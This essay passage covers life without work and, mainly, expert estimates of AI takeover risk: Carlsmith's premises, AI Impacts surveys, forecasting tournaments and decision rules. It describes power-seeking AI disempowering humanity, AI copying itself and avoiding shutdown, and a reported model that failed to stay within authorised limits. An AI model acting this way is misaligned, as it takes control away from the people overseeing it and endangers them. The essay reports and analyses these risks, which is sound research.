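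Games probably cannot replace everything that work provides. A nurse gets some of her satisfaction from knowing that a patient would have been worse off without her, and no game provides that. People absorbed in virtual worlds would also depend on whoever owned the computers, so Danaher's answer to the loss of purpose could leave them with even less power.

### What unemployment and retirement can show

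Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel did the classic study of life without work in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Loans from the village library fell by about half, although the researchers had expected people to use their free time. Men walked slowly and could hardly say how they had spent the day. Women, who still had households to run, kept a firmer routine. Jahoda later argued that, besides a wage, a job gives people regular hours, company, a shared purpose and a place in society.

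In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies and found the same pattern, with psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people and 16 per cent of people with jobs. Some of the gap arises because unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that follow the same people over time show that losing a job also harms their mental health.

Retired people have no job either, and most of them cope much better. In a 2014 study of German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although their days hardly changed. Their neighbours now saw them as pensioners instead of people who ought to have a job. Similarly, Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment in Britain hurt people less if many others around them were also out of work.

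Much of the misery of unemployment may therefore come from poverty and shame, and there would be less of both in a rich society where hardly anyone worked. Retirement is a favourable comparison, though, because retired people have careers to look back on, usually chose roughly when to stop, and live among younger people who keep the hospitals and shops running. Nobody has observed a whole generation that grew up without expecting to be needed. Such a generation might find other sources of pride, as aristocrats did for centuries, but aristocrats had land, servants and power.

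## How likely do experts think a takeover is, and how good are their estimates?

Serious researchers put the chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity anywhere from well under 1 per cent to near certainty. Most of them don't explain how they reached their number, which makes it hard to see where they disagree. Joe Carlsmith, whose argument about power-seeking Thorstad criticises, does explain his.

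### Six steps to 5 per cent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. He divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

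| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
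| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the third premise only 40 per cent, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many faults and because companies fear lawsuits and public anger. He also put the fifth below half, because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than losing control of the world.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the result. Adding ten points to each of the first five raises the result to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he found defensible, he got results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he admits that even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10 per cent. A reader who now considers the first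 two premises certain would get about 10 per cent from the other four. A reader who accepts Thorstad's criticism and halves the original probabilities of the third and fourth premises would get 1.3 per cent.

Some critics object to the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, calls one version of the problem the "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely give any step more than 90 per cent, and at that rate a claim split into ten steps cannot come out above 35 per cent (0.9^10), however good the evidence. People also struggle to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, that would be strong evidence that people are bad at controlling them, and 40 per cent for the next step might be too low. A catastrophe could also happen by a route outside these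 steps, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity, so Carlsmith treats his figure as a lower bound.

The method can also make the estimate too high. People who have no idea whether a step is true often say about 50 per cent, and six answers of 50 per cent multiply to 1.6 per cent. The method will therefore almost never give an estimate of one in a million, even if that is the right answer. Using fewer steps does not solve the problem, because people judging a single vivid scenario can overlook how many things would have to go wrong. Carlsmith repeated the calculation with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though by then he was used to his original numbers.

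### What AI researchers answer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Like the survival questions in public polls, this one does not separate takeover from human misuse.

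AI Impacts published the next round of its survey in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

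Many respondents seem to have no settled number in mind. In 2023 AI Impacts asked another random group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for all causes together, although one cause cannot be more likely than a set that includes it.

The forecasts about work are even more puzzling. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation only by 2116. In the latest round the dates were 2042 and 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so once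 machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation too. The researchers at AI Impacts do not know why the latest dates are 56 years apart. Perhaps people picture a particular surgeon or teacher when they hear "occupation", and something more abstract when they hear "task".

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the 2023 answers to the two questions and suggests quoting a range, from a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80 per cent chance by 2103. That is a fairer summary than either date alone. The forecast date for all tasks also moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a large shift for one year.

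Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question and to its connection with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Frightened people may also be more likely to answer. Only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10 per cent did in the following round. Roughly 4 per cent of everyone contacted for the latest survey answered and put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

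AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result. The invitation did not mention risk, 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and only about one in ten had a particular interest in the social effects of very advanced machines. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or not at all also gave a median of 5 per cent. But this answer weakens the survey as expert evidence, because people who have hardly thought about a question are not experts on it, even if they are experts on building AI.

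A separate survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to look them up.

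Even researchers who take extinction seriously usually worry more about other things. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46 per cent were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. When other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI scientists an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk, Portfolio reports. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent preferred faster progress over the next five years and 34 per cent preferred slower progress.

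### Do good forecasters agree?

Experts on AI are not necessarily good at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests about politics and economics. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and about 2 per cent. The participants argued for months, with prizes for persuasive explanations, but the two groups' estimates hardly got closer.

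The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a closer study, which it published in 2024. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Both groups expected very powerful AI this century. They also gave similar odds, 40 and 30 per cent, that AI would cause some terrible outcome within a thousand years. They disagreed mainly about speed, with the sceptics expecting slower change and more time for people to react.

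The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. The best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off, but they expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about a twentieth. The groups could therefore still disagree almost as much in 2030.

Both superforecasters and experts have underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3 per cent that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear relation between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

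A group with much shorter timelines did better on the tests. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that its volunteers' combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public interest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that they were mostly junior AI professionals, and that three quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to do every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their success is a reason to take short timelines seriously, which is relevant to Carlsmith's first premise. It tells us little about his later premises, because the forecasters did not have to predict what a powerful system would do if it had the chance to take control.

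In 2026 the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, was still fairly cautious about how soon AGI would arrive. In its June update, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's people, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Bloomberg considers the panel the best attempt at such forecasts, and concluded that AI will probably not kill us all but that the odds are still worryingly high.

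Some alarming estimates use a much lower threshold for catastrophe than an AI takeover. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But they counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed. Most of the risks they feared have nothing to do with machines taking over.

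### What can distort the numbers

The most quoted estimates come from people who chose to speak, and colleagues who thought the danger negligible had less reason to do so. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports this figure and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback, gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk"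 of irreversible loss of control very soon. Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because they cover different periods and conditions.

Audiences select themselves too. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and extinction, attendees' mean estimate of the risk was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The question differed slightly and AI had advanced since then, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the whole gap. Carlsmith worries about a similar bias in himself, because most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already find it frightening.

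Experts' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the leading companies. Company staff may know more because they see unreleased systems, but they may also be biased by working among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress. AI Impacts probably surveys too few of them, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

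Even the way people express a probability can change it enormously. In a survey of the American public connected with the 2022 tournament, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. When they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "one in so many", the median was about one in 15 million. Most people have little practice with small probabilities, and "5 per cent" may often mean only "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI researchers use probabilities more than the public does, but their answer to the narrower question was twice as high, which suggests that they also have trouble with small probabilities.

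Boudry thinks the wrong experts are being asked. He argues that knowing how to build a neural network does not make someone an authority on what it takes for a creature to have goals. Biologists and psychologists have studied that question for longer, and people without their knowledge may read their own motives into machines. He has a point, but reading human traits into machines can also reassure people wrongly. An assistant that is polite and apologises for its errors can seem like a well-meaning person, but its manners are poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

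Fiction can also raise or lower people's estimates. Decades of films about robot revolts make takeover easy to imagine, and people tend to overrate the likelihood of things they can easily imagine. The same films also make the idea sound childish, so a sensible person may dismiss an argument because it resembles a film plot.

Companies can profit from alarm, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and because strict rules can shut out smaller rivals. AI safety charities also raise money from alarm. But companies that sell AI or the chips for it also have a reason to reassure people, since fear leads to regulation. Coxon wrote that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that executives are more frightened in private than in public, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.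 Outsiders cannot check what people say in private, but he gave up his job, which is better evidence of sincerity than a press release, though a sincere person can still be wrong.

The biggest problem with these estimates is that AI has never taken over the world, so experts can't work out the risk from past cases as insurers do for house fires. Their estimates therefore depend heavily on what they compare AI with. No new technology has wiped out humanity so far, which suggests a tiny risk. The risk looks much higher if AI is compared to the arrival of a more capable species, since chimpanzees now depend on human goodwill. Carlsmith uses this second comparison cautiously, because chimpanzees had no part in designing humans.

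We will not quickly learn who is right by waiting, either. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years while the other gives 1 per cent. If the decade passes safely, we should then trust the second over the first by only about 52 to 48, because they had given that outcome a 99 per cent and a 90 per cent chance respectively. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

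### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments and companies have to decide what to do anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. The standard method is to compare expected values, which means multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a safety rule delays AI-designed medicines that would have saved 2 million lives, but lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction saves 8 million lives on average, so the rule is justified. A reduction of 0.01 points would save only 800,000 and the rule would do more harm than good, but nobody can measure the difference between those two reductions.

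The method also gives odd results when the stakes are very large. If one counts a trillion possible future people, even reducing the risk by one in 100,000 is worth 10 million lives and outweighs the medicines. Anyone who can describe a big enough disaster could justify almost any sacrifice this way, however weak the evidence for it.

The precautionary principle avoids the multiplication. Governments adopted it for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Boudry argues that people who apply it count the risks of a new technology but overlook the harm of going without it. In 2021 Denmark, Britain and other countries restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots, although he says COVID caused far more. He also blames opposition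 to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. The principle can also contradict itself, because somebody can always imagine a catastrophe that a banned technology would have prevented, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

These objections are strong against a rule that bans anything that could lead to a frightening scenario, but weaker against the Rio Declaration, which requires only cost-effective measures. Boudry's exception for irreversible catastrophes follows Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and long-standing critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle". Somebody still has to decide which scenarios are realistic enough for it to apply, so people will still disagree about whose judgement to trust.

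Safety regulators often set a limit on tolerable risk. American nuclear regulators aim for less than a one in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core will be damaged. The superforecasters, who were the sceptical side of the tournament, put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent by 2100. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, that is about one in 20,000 per year, or half the limit for core damage at a single reactor. Engineers can test pumps and valves to support their figure, but nobody can do that for the forecast. Still, a government need not believe the alarmed experts to think that AI deserves serious safety rules. Whether it should stop development altogether depends much more on whether they or the sceptics are right.

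Official assessments mostly avoid giving a single probability of takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chairs, instead describes what the evidence supports on particular questions. On whether AI could fit six years of progress into two, for example, it cites a pilot study in which the median estimate was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 per cent in a scenario where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Such conditional estimates are more useful to a government than a single probability of takeover, because officials can watch for the condition and prepare a response.

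AI companies similarly set thresholds for dangerous abilities, test each model against them, and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level, and restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic wrote in June that its Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These ratings describe what a model can do if somebody directs it or if it tries, but they don't estimate how likely it is to try.

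OpenAI's next decision was more relevant to that question. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. But the company gave up sales by holding the model back, which makes its finding easier to believe than a reassuring one would have been.
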